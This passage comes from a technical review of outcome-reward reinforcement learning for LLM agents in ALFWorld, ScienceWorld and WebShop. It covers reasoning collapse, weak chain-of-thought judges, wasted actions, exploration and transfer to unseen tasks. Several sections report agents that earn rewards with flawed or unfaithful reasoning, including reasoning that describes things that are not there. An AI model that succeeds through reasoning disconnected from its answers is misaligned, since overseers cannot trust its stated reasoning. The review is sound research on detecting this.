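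They also ran the training themselves and judged the reasoning throughout. The share of correct answers with reasoning they judged sound rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. β must have been close to 1 on these questions, since attempts with flawed reasoning were succeeding too. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, training has no signal to remove the remaining flaws.

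These results depend on the judge, which an audit found to be weak. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions by newer models in controlled ways. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning but not the final answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Of two larger judges, one accepted 93% of both sets and the other 98%. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The larger judges' acceptance rates fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and fell less if the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer.

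The gap between the two measures also shrank with newer models, from an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation to 4.1 for its successors. The newer models may reason better, but judges that miss planted errors can't establish that. The original result still has some value despite the audit, because the judges rejected many correct answers from the older models. They may have been reacting to large gaps or disorder in the writing, which are easier to spot than one wrong digit.

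The same caution applies to less favourable results. In *CRoS* (2026), a model trained on outcomes alone answered correctly in 50.7% of single attempts, but only 23.4% also had approved reasoning.

### Collapse in agents that see images

The strongest claim that reasoning decays comes from a study of agents that work from images. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on a card game. The agent sees four cards and builds a formula, one number or operator at a time, that uses all of them to make 24. It receives a reward of 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal action or a wrong formula. During training with PPO, the agent began to write nearly the same thought whatever cards it saw, and then issued illegal actions. *GTR* calls this **thought collapse** and attributes it to the lack of any supervision of the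 thoughts.

The proposed remedy, guided thought reinforcement (GTR), uses GPT-4o to check and rewrite the agent's thought at every step. The agent learns to imitate the corrected thoughts while PPO trains its actions.

| Agent | Success in the card game | Success in ALFWorld from images |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 6% |
| PPO on environment rewards | 2.5% | 4% |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, no PPO | 11.0% | – |
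| GTR | 17.5% | 17% |

A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and so did the smaller model when Wei and colleagues trained it for twice as long. When they gradually reduced the weight on the corrections, the collapse appeared to return.

However, the corrections did more than supervise the agent's reasoning. GPT-4o could run a program that finds formulas equal to 24, so the agent was also learning from a stronger solver. Imitation alone, without PPO, accounted for over half of the improvement. GTR also rewarded correct formatting and ended hopeless attempts early.

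The experiment also does not show that outcome rewards generally cause collapse. Collapse was rare in three easier card games, where PPO raised success from 59.5% to 90.5%, from 39.0% to 48.0% and from 25.5% to 40.1%. In ALFWorld with text observations, Feng and colleagues' smallest GRPO agent also started near zero but learned to solve most tasks. Low initial success alone therefore does not explain the failure with images. The image-based agent also had to recognise what it saw, and it trained for about 30 hours on a single GPU. PPO may have had almost nothing useful to reinforce because the agent succeeded so rarely and collected so few samples.

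The training could have made the agent's reasoning worse because the program substituted a random legal action whenever the agent's output contained no recognisable command. An incoherent output could therefore be rewarded for an action the agent never chose.

### Repeated reasoning in text agents

Text agents can also start repeating stock phrases. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters in three small games, and a 3-billion-parameter model in WebShop. In a game where the agent chose between two slot-machine arms, its reasoning was varied at first but became repetitive, a pattern they call the **Echo Trap**. Success in the small games rose and then collapsed, while in WebShop it kept improving.

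The reasoning also got shorter. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it fell from 307 to 90 tokens per response over 200 training steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a late and infrequent reward can't show whether an agent reasoned coherently or succeeded by lucky trial and error, and they give examples of agents that earned high rewards despite describing things that weren't there.

Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, though. In the slot-machine game, the agent's reasoning fell from 66 tokens to 18, and it reached 100% success. In a version where the obvious guess was wrong, the agent still used about 31 tokens, which suggests that some of the reasoning that disappeared elsewhere was unnecessary.

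The collapse also had a remedy that didn't change the reward. The warning sign was a drop in how much rewards varied among attempts at the same task. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, this variation dropped at about step 40, and average reward collapsed at about step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse with PPO but helped less with GRPO.

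A follow-up tested whether the reasoning still responded to the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety of an agent's reasoning Z into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

X is the agent's full input and Z is its reasoning. H(Z|X) measures how much the reasoning varies when X stays the same, and I(X;Z) measures how much it depends on X. An agent can respond to the same puzzle with many different paragraphs that are all unrelated to it, and ordinary entropy measures would miss this. The test for this problem calculated which of the current prompts made each piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning responds to its prompt, that should usually be the prompt that produced it.

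In their runs, this dependence fell before success did. They call the result template collapse and attribute it to groups whose rewards barely differ. In these groups, the outcome reward produces almost no update, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output, still act on every response. Noise and these two terms weaken the link between the reasoning and the task. The explanation fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty, because the penalty pulls the agent towards an untrained model whose reasoning may still respond to the task.

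One experiment tested the role of reward variation by training four Sokoban agents with Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different quarter of the tasks, ranked by how much their rewards varied. From the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least, success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the dependence score was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. Choosing tasks with varied rewards raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO, but it lowered GRPO's success in FrozenLake by three points.

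This is evidence that reasoning can decay, but it suggests the cause is a lack of useful comparisons rather than the absence of step rewards. The decay also isn't limited to training on final success, since the Sokoban reward was not purely pass or fail.

An agent can succeed more often even when its reasoning depends less on the task. In another Sokoban run, Wang, Gui and colleagues kept every task but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

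### Evidence that helps only in combination

Some useful steps get almost no credit because they pay off only when several others are also right. *LongRLVR* examines this in questions about long documents, where a model has to find the relevant passages before it can answer. If δ is the most that a passage can add to the reward, and p is the chance of selecting it, the push towards selecting it lies between zero and

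$$p(1-p)\,\delta\,\Pr(\text{the other passages that make it useful are already selected})$$

Suppose an answer needs five passages and the model selects each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. For any one passage, the other four are all selected in only 0.8% of attempts, so the reward's push toward selecting that passage is about 120 times weaker than if the other four were always present. The push is never negative, so under these assumptions the outcome reward still teaches the model to gather evidence, but the model learns this very slowly.

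Chen, Shieh and Bing had the model first list the passages it would use and then answer. They added a reward for how well the list matched the passages a larger model had marked as necessary. They trained on 46,000 questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with eight attempts per question. The table gives accuracy on three tests for Qwen2.5-14B-1M, a 14-billion-parameter model built for long documents.

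| Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| Reward for answers | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| Reward for answers and passages | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

Rewarding answers alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RULER-QA from 62.77 to 67.80, but the combined reward raised it to 80.33. During training with the answer reward alone, the share of necessary passages that the model found soon stopped rising, as the theory predicts.

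This is good evidence that rewarding a model for finding the necessary passages can speed up learning. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the model had the whole document from the start and answered in one turn. An agent looking for a mug does face a similar difficulty, since finding the mug earns nothing unless the agent also washes it and puts it in the right place. But the passage reward also required labels showing which passages were necessary, and most environments don't supply such labels.

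### Grading the reasoning itself

Success rates can't show whether an agent's reasoning has improved, so the reasoning has to be assessed separately. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards alone on 40 kinds of puzzle and maths problem, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

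Their first measure is whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer, p_k, with the probability after the full reasoning, p_T. The score is the average difference:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match. A score near zero means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The other measure is whether someone else could follow the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was given the text with the answer removed and asked to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

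Training lowered the first score on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. This fits the middle row of the table for Wen and colleagues' theorem, where the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, so the reward doesn't favor better reasoning.

The model's starting point made a large difference. For eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model. The same outcome-only training then raised dependence to about 0.4 and clarity to about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without the explanations. This strengthens the suspicion that RLVMR's demonstrations, as well as its step rewards, improved its agent's reasoning.

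But an answer can depend on clearly written reasoning that is wrong, so neither score measures soundness. Studies that grade errors directly give mixed results:

- *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a judge to count mistakes by a 7-billion-parameter model. Outcome-only training reduced errors in derivation, copying and arithmetic, generally by more than supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning did.
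- *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that training made reasoning on school maths problems more coherent from step to step, without ensuring that the whole argument was valid.
- Palandye and colleagues found that the share of valid reasoning fell from 56% to 40% after a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on answers. They graded only 45 questions, so the drop is about seven solutions and could easily be chance.

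A decisive test would grade an agent's reasoning in the same situations before and after training, without telling the grader whether the attempt succeeded. ALFWorld would suit this test well because its simulator tracks where every object is, so a program could check many of the agent's statements, such as "the mug is in the fridge" or "I have already cleaned it". For reasoning that a program can't check, researchers could first test the grader on planted errors, as Taşaltı and colleagues did.

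The grades should separate false statements that led to a bad command from those that made no difference. If the averaging argument is right, outcome-only training should make the harmful statements less common, while the frequency of the harmless ones should change in no consistent direction. If reasoning decays because nothing rewards it directly, the harmless ones should become steadily more common, even in runs with many mixed groups.

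## Whether invalid and repeated actions become rarer

Training on final success should reduce wasted commands more directly than flawed reasoning, because every wasted command uses up a step, while a false remark matters only if it affects a command. Agents usually issue fewer invalid actions after training, but many of the training runs also penalised invalid actions. Studies also count waste so differently that the same behaviour can look rare in one and common in another.

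### How studies count wasted steps

Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, check each command against the environment's current list of valid commands. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* mostly relies on the environment's reply, and *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* looks at where the agent goes.

| Study | Invalid or failed step | Repeated step |
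|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Command missing from the valid list, or unreadable output | Same command earlier in the rollout |
| *Productive State-Space Exploration* | ALFWorld: "Nothing happens" or no well-formed command. WebShop: no well-formed command | Same command or same observation earlier in the rollout |
| *Credit Assignment* | Step with no effect | Move to a place the agent has already visited |

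In the twelve-step mug rollout, all three would count the attempt to wash the mug from across the room as a failure. The first two would count two repeated steps: reopening the empty cabinet and repeating the washing command at the sink, where it works. The third would count none, because the agent never revisits a place. None would count the inventory check as waste.

The WebShop rule helps explain why GiGPO's invalid action rate there was only 0.14%. Clicking a button that isn't on the page returns the same page, so it counts as a repeated step rather than an invalid one. In ScienceWorld, the invalid action count can instead be too high, because Qiao and colleagues count some navigation commands as invalid when they are missing from the list, even though the environment accepts them.

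How often an agent takes invalid actions also depends on the prompt. In all three studies, the ALFWorld prompt lists the valid commands, so an invalid action there usually means the agent failed to pick from the list. In ScienceWorld, Qiao and colleagues give the agent only command templates and objects, so it has to work out which combinations are allowed.

The method of averaging can change a rate just as much. *Productive State-Space Exploration* recorded every step of a GiGPO agent in 128 ALFWorld rollouts. On average, the agent took 14.7 steps per rollout, including 10.2 moves, and visited 3.7 different places. About 6.6 moves per rollout must therefore have returned to a place it had already visited, which is 64% of moves or 45% of all steps. The paper reports a revisit rate of 31.5% because it calculates the rate for each rollout and then averages those rates. This gives a failed rollout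 that spends 50 steps revisiting the same places the same weight as a successful rollout of eight steps.

That paper also reports conflicting figures for the GiGPO agent, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. Its summary gives 32.3 steps per rollout and a repeated action rate of 45.31%, while the detailed analysis gives 14.7 steps and a 16.7% rate of duplicate observations. Different definitions of repetition can't explain the difference in steps, so the 45.31% figure is weaker evidence of looping than it first appears.

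The share of wasted steps can also fall just because the agent succeeds more often, even if its successful and failed rollouts look the same as before. Suppose a success takes 10 steps with no failed commands, and a failure takes 50 steps with 20 failed commands. Failed commands make up 33% of all steps if half the rollouts succeed, but 14% if 90% succeed.

### What the penalty teaches when every attempt fails

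When every rollout in a group fails, the default invalid-action penalty of 0.1 in Feng and colleagues' code can still produce a large update. According to *Credit Assignment*, the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward of the invalid step itself, so the update may target individual steps and not just whole rollouts.

Suppose the eight failed attempts at a task contain 100 steps, of which 20 are invalid. Eighty steps have a reward of 0 and twenty have −0.1, so the mean is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04. If the trainer standardises rewards over all the steps in the group, the advantages are

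$$A_{\text{valid}}=\frac{0+0.02}{0.04}=+0.5,\qquad A_{\text{invalid}}=\frac{-0.1+0.02}{0.04}=-2.0$$

The agent gets +0.5 both for finding the mug and for opening an empty drawer for the tenth time, so it can learn only which actions are valid from the rewards in this group.

The paper doesn't specify whether the trainer standardises over steps or over whole rollouts, so the exact values are only illustrative. If the trainer standardises over rollouts, even the invalid steps of a rollout with few errors get a positive advantage.

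Groups in which every attempt fails are common at the start of training. In the first iteration with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they made up 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop. In those groups, only the penalty could make one attempt's reward differ from another's.

It is less clear which mistakes the penalty covers. In another experiment, the same paper lists an output with no valid action and a command that returns "Nothing happens" as separate faults. If the trainer makes the same distinction, it may penalise only outputs it can't turn into a command, in which case trying to wash a mug from across the room would not be penalised.

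### Failed commands fall, but agents still circle

*Credit Assignment* also measured how agents spent their steps in ALFWorld. The trained agents in the table had 150 training iterations with the default penalty, and their figures cover 2,520 test rollouts per method from three training runs. The untrained figures come from 128 rollouts in the first training iteration of one run, so differences in sampling may explain some of the change.

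| | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per rollout | 45.5 | 27.2 | 15.7 |
| Steps with no effect | 38% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 17% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| Moves to a new place | 10% | 14.0% | 23.7% |

Steps with no effect fell from about 17 per rollout before training to 4.6 with GRPO and 0.3 with GiGPO. Returns to known places rose from 7.8 per rollout to 11.6 with GRPO and barely changed with GiGPO, at 7.5. GiGPO's high percentage of returns therefore comes from its shorter rollouts.

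Before training, the agent spent 10.6 steps per rollout looking around, checking the inventory and examining objects. The paper doesn't give this figure for the trained agents, but it can be at most the number of steps left over in the table, about seven for GRPO and four for GiGPO. Those leftover steps also include useful actions such as taking and cleaning objects, so the number spent looking and checking must have fallen considerably.

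Some returns are necessary, for example to put a second pillow where the first one went. In solved rollouts, returns made up 28.9% of steps for GRPO and 27.8% for GiGPO. The averages imply about 51% for GRPO's failed rollouts and 74% for GiGPO's. A failing GiGPO agent rarely issues a useless command, but most of its steps are returns to places it has already visited.

On the same games, GiGPO succeeded in 596 rollouts that GRPO failed, and the reverse happened in 56. Much of GiGPO's lower waste therefore comes from having fewer 50-step failures. An agent trained with added step scores succeeded in 195 rollouts that both of the others failed, so at least some of the remaining failures were on solvable tasks.

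*Productive State-Space Exploration* found a similar pattern while training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with PPO and no added reward for exploration. Between around training steps 25 and 100, success rose from 11.4% to 41.9%, and the share of the agent's steps that produced "Nothing happens" fell from 45.7% to 31.3%. The share of moves that returned to a known place barely changed, going from 67.4% to 68.9%. These figures come from a single run, which probably included the penalty, since the paper kept the framework's other defaults.

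The agents may have circled partly because the prompt in both papers showed them only their last two turns. An agent could still learn to search the room in a fixed order, but that order may not suit a new room.

### Training without a penalty

Qiao and colleagues' ALFWorld runs come closer to testing the outcome reward alone. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training includes no invalid-action penalty, KL penalty or entropy bonus. Each rollout stops after 30 turns.

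They mainly study how to prepare an agent for this training. In their method, **on-policy warmup**, the student model attempts the task. For each token the student writes, a larger teacher model supplies its own most likely token at that point, and the student learns to predict it. The student therefore gets guidance in situations caused by its own mistakes, which the teacher's demonstrations may never include. After 40 warmup steps, the student trains for 60 steps with GRPO and no teacher.

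They also give a theoretical reason why this could help with all-failed groups. Let ε be the divergence between student and teacher, added up over a whole rollout. If the teacher succeeds with probability p_T, the student's probability of success is at least

$$p_T-\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

With a teacher that succeeds half the time and an ε of 0.08, the student succeeds at least 30% of the time. But small differences add up over a long rollout. An average divergence of 0.001 per token over 5,000 tokens gives an ε of 5, which is too large for the formula to guarantee any success. Qiao and colleagues trained on a simpler loss than the one in the theorem, so the support for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

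The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. ALFWorld figures are success rates, and ScienceWorld figures are scores out of 100 that give credit for partial progress. "Unseen" means new instances of familiar task types.

| Preparation before GRPO | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's rollouts | 83.9% | 80.3% | 60.5 | 61.9 |
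| Imitating only its successful rollouts | 89.0% | 87.8% | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| GRPO on separate tasks | 82.7% | 76.5% | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| On-policy warmup | 96.1% | 96.7% | 87.3 | 68.2 |
| None, 100 steps of GRPO | 89.4% | 86.6% | 61.2 | 61.2 |

On-policy warmup did best in every column, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Two agents in the table received 100 steps of GRPO without a teacher, yet they differ by ten points on unseen ALFWorld tasks. One of them switched to new tasks and restarted its optimiser after 40 steps, while the other did neither. With a second training seed, on-policy warmup's lead over GRPO preparation, averaged over 100 further steps, shrank from 13.0 to 6.6 points on seen tasks and from 20.1 to 9.5 on unseen ones.

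Qiao and colleagues measured invalid and repeated actions before and after the 60 GRPO steps. These figures are for seen ALFWorld tasks.

| Model and preparation | Invalid actions | Repeated actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, teacher's rollouts | 23.3% → 16.8% | 60.1% → 24.2% | 6.1% → 45.3% |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 28.9% → 16.2% | 38.5% → 27.9% | 20.1% → 65.5% |
| 1.7B, on-policy warmup | 8.0% → 3.5% | 18.5% → 20.1% | 46.5% → 86.4% |
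| 4B, teacher's rollouts | 12.6% → 7.2% | 29.3% → 19.7% | 29.6% → 83.9% |
| 4B, GRPO | 9.9% → 10.4% | 22.7% → 17.6% | 56.0% → 82.7% |
| 4B, on-policy warmup | 6.1% → 5.2% | 16.4% → 12.9% | 46.8% → 96.1% |

Invalid actions became rarer in five of these six runs, and in both runs that began by imitating only successful rollouts. Embodied Planner-R1 also nearly stopped issuing them without a penalty, so a penalty isn't necessary for the decline, at least when the prompt lists the valid commands. Success can also improve without this decline, since the larger agent prepared with GRPO gained 27 points while about a tenth of its actions stayed invalid.

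Another of their tests suggests that agents learned less about validity than the table implies. They took 447 situations, each four or twelve actions into a rollout, from differently prepared agents and had every 4B agent choose the next action in each. Over 40 steps of GRPO, the share of invalid actions fell only from 7.4% to 6.3% for the agent that had imitated the teacher's rollouts. It stayed near 6% for the agent prepared with GRPO and near 5.5% for the agent prepared with on-policy warmup.

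Much of the fall in ordinary rollouts may therefore come from the agent getting into fewer situations where it tends to go wrong. However, the test uses situations after four or twelve actions, so it leaves out the late part of a long failure, where an agent is most likely to be stuck.

In ScienceWorld, invalid actions sometimes became more common. After GRPO, the smaller agent that had imitated the teacher's rollouts went from 37.2% invalid actions to 76.8% on seen tasks, while its score rose from 4.0 to 33.4. Some of those actions may have been navigation commands that worked despite being missing from the list. The earlier rate also made the agent look better than it was, because 87.8% of its actions before GRPO were repeats, and an agent can keep its invalid rate low by repeating one permitted command. Repeats then fell to 48.6%, and the agent seems to have tried more things, many of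 them invalid.

Repeated actions declined more consistently than invalid ones. They fell in seven of the eight ALFWorld runs and in all eight ScienceWorld runs, on both seen and unseen tasks. Part of this decline must come from agents finishing sooner, since a longer rollout has more earlier commands to repeat.

### Making the same mistake again

Two agents can take invalid actions in about the same share of rollouts but waste very different amounts of time repeating them. Before GRPO, the 4B agent took at least one invalid action in 50.9% of its rollouts on seen ALFWorld tasks after imitating the teacher's rollouts, and in 50.0% after on-policy warmup. But identical invalid actions issued back to back made up 3.93% of all actions after imitation and only 0.66% after on-policy warmup.

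Across seen and unseen tasks, invalid commands that the agent had not tried before made up 3.0% to 3.5% of actions after every kind of preparation. Repeated invalid commands ranged from 3.2% after on-policy warmup to 10.2% after imitating successful rollouts, so the agents differed mainly in how often they repeated an error.

One task was to put a clean egg in the microwave. The agent that had imitated the teacher's rollouts found the egg, put it in the microwave without washing it, and then wrote "end" eleven times until the rollout stopped. The game replied "Nothing happens" each time, because "end" isn't a command in ALFWorld. The prompt had listed the valid commands, and the agent acted as if the task were finished, so the error looks more like a failure to notice that the egg was still dirty than ignorance of the commands. The agent with on-policy warmup searched for longer, washed the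 egg and finished in 29 steps.

Qiao and colleagues then removed the teacher's guidance wherever the student repeated an invalid command, which affected only 0.35% of the tokens. For comparison, they removed a similar amount of guidance at random. At the end of warmup, the student's commands were valid about equally often in both cases. In the first 20 steps of GRPO, success on seen tasks rose by 34.6 points after the targeted removal and 42.0 points after the random removal. Learning to recover from an error may therefore speed up later training even when it doesn't change the overall error rate, although each condition had only one run.

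Agents trained with the outcome reward still repeat errors, but not often. The GiGPO agent in *Productive State-Space Exploration* issued 37 invalid commands in 128 rollouts in familiar rooms, and 19 of them exactly repeated a command that had already failed in the same rollout. It followed an invalid command with a valid one 88.9% of the time in familiar rooms and 78.1% of the time in new rooms. A few rollouts contained many of the invalid commands, including one in a new room that had 12.

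The PPO agent was worse after its 100 training steps. In one game, it had to cool a mug. It picked up the mug, went to the sink, and then kept issuing a command to go where it already was. Of its 50 steps in that game, 31 returned "Nothing happens".

### Why the search stays narrow

An agent that repeats actions may have become worse at exploring during training, or it may never have explored well. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* by telling agents to explore for up to 100 steps without a task, then measuring what fraction of a fixed list of places, objects and possible interactions each agent had discovered. Averaged over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, GRPO training on tasks lowered this coverage from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

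For Qwen2.5-7B, much of the drop in coverage came from stopping early. In ALFWorld, its exploration fell from 36.8 steps to 11.8 after training and its coverage from 19.3% to 11.2%, so it discovered more per step. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks may not teach it to keep exploring when it has no task. The complaint about circling fits Qwen3-4B better. In ALFWorld, its exploration rose from 19.2 steps to 35.5 after training, but its coverage fell slightly, from 35.5% to 32.8%.

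Ye and colleagues then mixed exploration into training by rewarding one rollout for coverage for every five rewarded for success. Success in ALFWorld rose from 94.4% to 96.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 84.6% to 90.5% for Qwen3-4B. Success in ScienceWorld rose less, by 1.9 and 0.3 points.

In failed rollouts, the repeated action rate was 63.4% for the agent trained only on tasks and 24.9% for the one that also trained on exploration. The first agent never recovered from an error, and the second recovered 20.1% of the time. Looking only at failures makes both agents appear worse than they usually are. Without a figure for the untrained agent, the comparison can't show whether training on tasks caused the repetition or just failed to remove it.

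The agent's reasoning could also narrow its choices. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured the entropy of the agent's commands, excluding its reasoning. During training in ALFWorld, this entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned before acting. They call this **exploration contraction** and argue that it makes the agent settle on a strategy too early.

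Their success rates partly support them. Removing the written reasoning raised GRPO's success rate in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 83.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 86.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model. It also raised success for GRPO in WebShop and for DAPO in both environments, but with PPO it lowered success in three of four comparisons. The 72.8% and 77.6% figures are identical to those reported by Feng and colleagues, so they may not come from new runs.

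Lower command entropy after reasoning doesn't prove that the agent explores less. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, and its reasoning leads to the sink in four and to the cabinets in the other four. Once the reasoning is written, the command is certain and its entropy is zero, but the agent still tries both places across the eight attempts. Exploration narrows only if different pieces of reasoning lead to the same command. Zhang and Zhang argue that this often happens. Sampling the reasoning many times in the same situation and counting the different commands that follow would test their claim.

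If they are right, it would help explain why circling survives training, since GRPO struggles to remove a habit that all the attempts share.

### Separating the penalty from the reward

Failed commands and idle looking become rarer during training, and failed commands usually do so even without a penalty. Well-trained agents also rarely repeat a failed command exactly, and the repeats that remain are concentrated in a few bad rollouts. Returning to places the agent has already searched is the most persistent waste, especially when the agent is failing. Many runs do penalize failed commands, and it is unknown how much of the drop in those runs comes from the penalty.

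Training three agents with different rewards could show whether the penalty for invalid actions explains their early decline. One agent would receive only the reward for success, another only the penalty, and a third both. All three would start from the same model and play the same games, with several training seeds each. If the agent with only the penalty stops issuing invalid actions as quickly as the agent with both, the penalty is enough to explain the decline. That agent might also learn to write "look" fifty times, which is always valid but achieves nothing. A fourth agent could receive the penalty only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail, which would show how much of the penalty's effect comes from groups where every attempt fails.

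These agents would soon differ in success rate and rollout length. The main comparison should therefore use a fixed set of saved situations, as Qiao and colleagues did, but with many taken from late in failed rollouts and just after a failed command. The researchers would count separately how often each agent's next output is unreadable, is a command the environment refuses, repeats a command that has just failed, or leads back to a place it has already searched. Running the whole experiment again with the full history in the prompt would show how much of the repetition occurs because agents can't see their earlier steps.

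## Performance on unseen task types in a familiar environment

An agent that repeats steps without making progress can still finish a chore it has practised, so counting wasted steps doesn't measure how well it will handle a new kind of task. Researchers test this by leaving some kinds of task out of training. Training on final success raises an agent's success rate on those tasks, though usually by less than on the kinds it practised. Some methods that do much better on practised tasks do almost no better on new ones.

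### Three levels of novelty

Cheng and colleagues train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several methods and compare the results on tasks at three levels of novelty. Familiar tasks have objects from training in new positions or quantities, new instances have different objects and instructions, and new types are kinds of task left out of training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | GRPO, final success only | GRPO, success averaged with step scores | GiGPO | RLVMR |
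|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| ALFWorld, new instances | 71.1 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, new types | 29.7 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 46.9 |
| ScienceWorld, new instances | 13.7 | 31.3 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new types | 10.9 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The columns are not equally reliable. Cheng and colleagues trained both GRPO agents themselves, four times each, but copied the GiGPO and RLVMR figures from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The copied figures have no measure of variation between runs. RLVMR's training was also shorter than the others', but it started from demonstrations.

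In ALFWorld, the outcome-only agent's success rate falls by 5.5 points on new instances of familiar task types and by another 41.4 points on new types. In ScienceWorld, the first drop is larger than the second, but the agent solves only a fifth of familiar tasks, so its success rate has little room to fall.

In ALFWorld, a reward that averages final success with hand-made step scores improves performance on familiar tasks and on new instances of them, but hardly at all on new task types. Someone who tested only new instances would have concluded that step scores greatly improve generalisation. The same reward looks better on ScienceWorld's new task types, where success rises from 10.9% to 18.0%, but the 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% runs from 9.3% to 26.6% and so includes the lower figure.

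Dividing credit among individual steps has mixed results. GiGPO beats GRPO by 18.3 points on ALFWorld's new task types, a larger lead than on the types used in training, but does worse than GRPO on ScienceWorld's new types. Its 4.7% success rate there would fit just 6 successes in 128 attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report almost equal rates on ScienceWorld's new types, 25.8% for GiGPO and 26.6% for GRPO. A shortage of recurring states could explain why GiGPO gained nothing, since without them it reduces to GRPO, but it wouldn't explain a loss.

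Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Zhang, Huang and colleagues list GRPO's 71.1% in new ALFWorld rooms as "out-of-domain", while Cheng and colleagues class it as in-distribution.

### How much of the drop is due to novelty

The fall from 71.1% to 29.7% may overstate the effect of novelty, because the held-out types could be harder anyway. When Feng and colleagues trained the same model on all six types with GRPO, it solved about 85% of simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 59.7% of cooling tasks and 53.5% of tasks with two objects.

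A better measure would be the share of the normal improvement that an agent gets without practising the type:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{S_{\text{held out}}-S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{practised}}-S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

All three success rates S are for the same task types. The first is for an agent that never trained on them, the second is for the original model, and the third is for an agent that trained on them.

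Suppose that Cheng and colleagues held out cooling and two-object tasks. Based on measurements in *Credit Assignment*, a GRPO agent that practised both would solve about 57% of them, and the untrained model about 7%. GRPO's transfer, the share of the gain from practice that carries over to unseen tasks, would then be (29.7 − 7)/(57 − 7), or about 45%. GiGPO solves roughly 78% of these tasks after practising them, so its transfer would be about 58%. These figures are rough because the inputs come from different test sets. But they suggest that outcome-only training teaches a good deal that applies to unseen tasks, and that novelty accounts for about 27 points of GRPO's drop instead of 41.

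A larger model with more training can also do well on unfamiliar tasks. The 14-billion-parameter CANOPY agent solved 66.1% of AppWorld's challenge tasks, which need applications that did not appear in training.

### Searching for a reward

To find a better reward than the simple average, Cheng and colleagues used DERL (dual-evolving reinforcement learning), which trains one model to write reward formulas and another to act on them. A round of the search has four steps:

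1. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, the proposer, writes eight formulas using the success score, the three step scores, numbers and arithmetic signs.
2. Each formula trains a separate agent for 40 epochs on four-fifths of the training tasks.
3. Each agent attempts the remaining fifth, and its success rate becomes the score of its formula. A formula that can't run scores 0.
4. GRPO compares the eight scores and updates the proposer.

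The search runs for 16 rounds in ALFWorld, then trains a new agent for 100 epochs with the best formula from the last round. A staged version chooses a new formula every 10 epochs in ALFWorld and every 33 in ScienceWorld, then trains a new agent with the same sequence of formulas.

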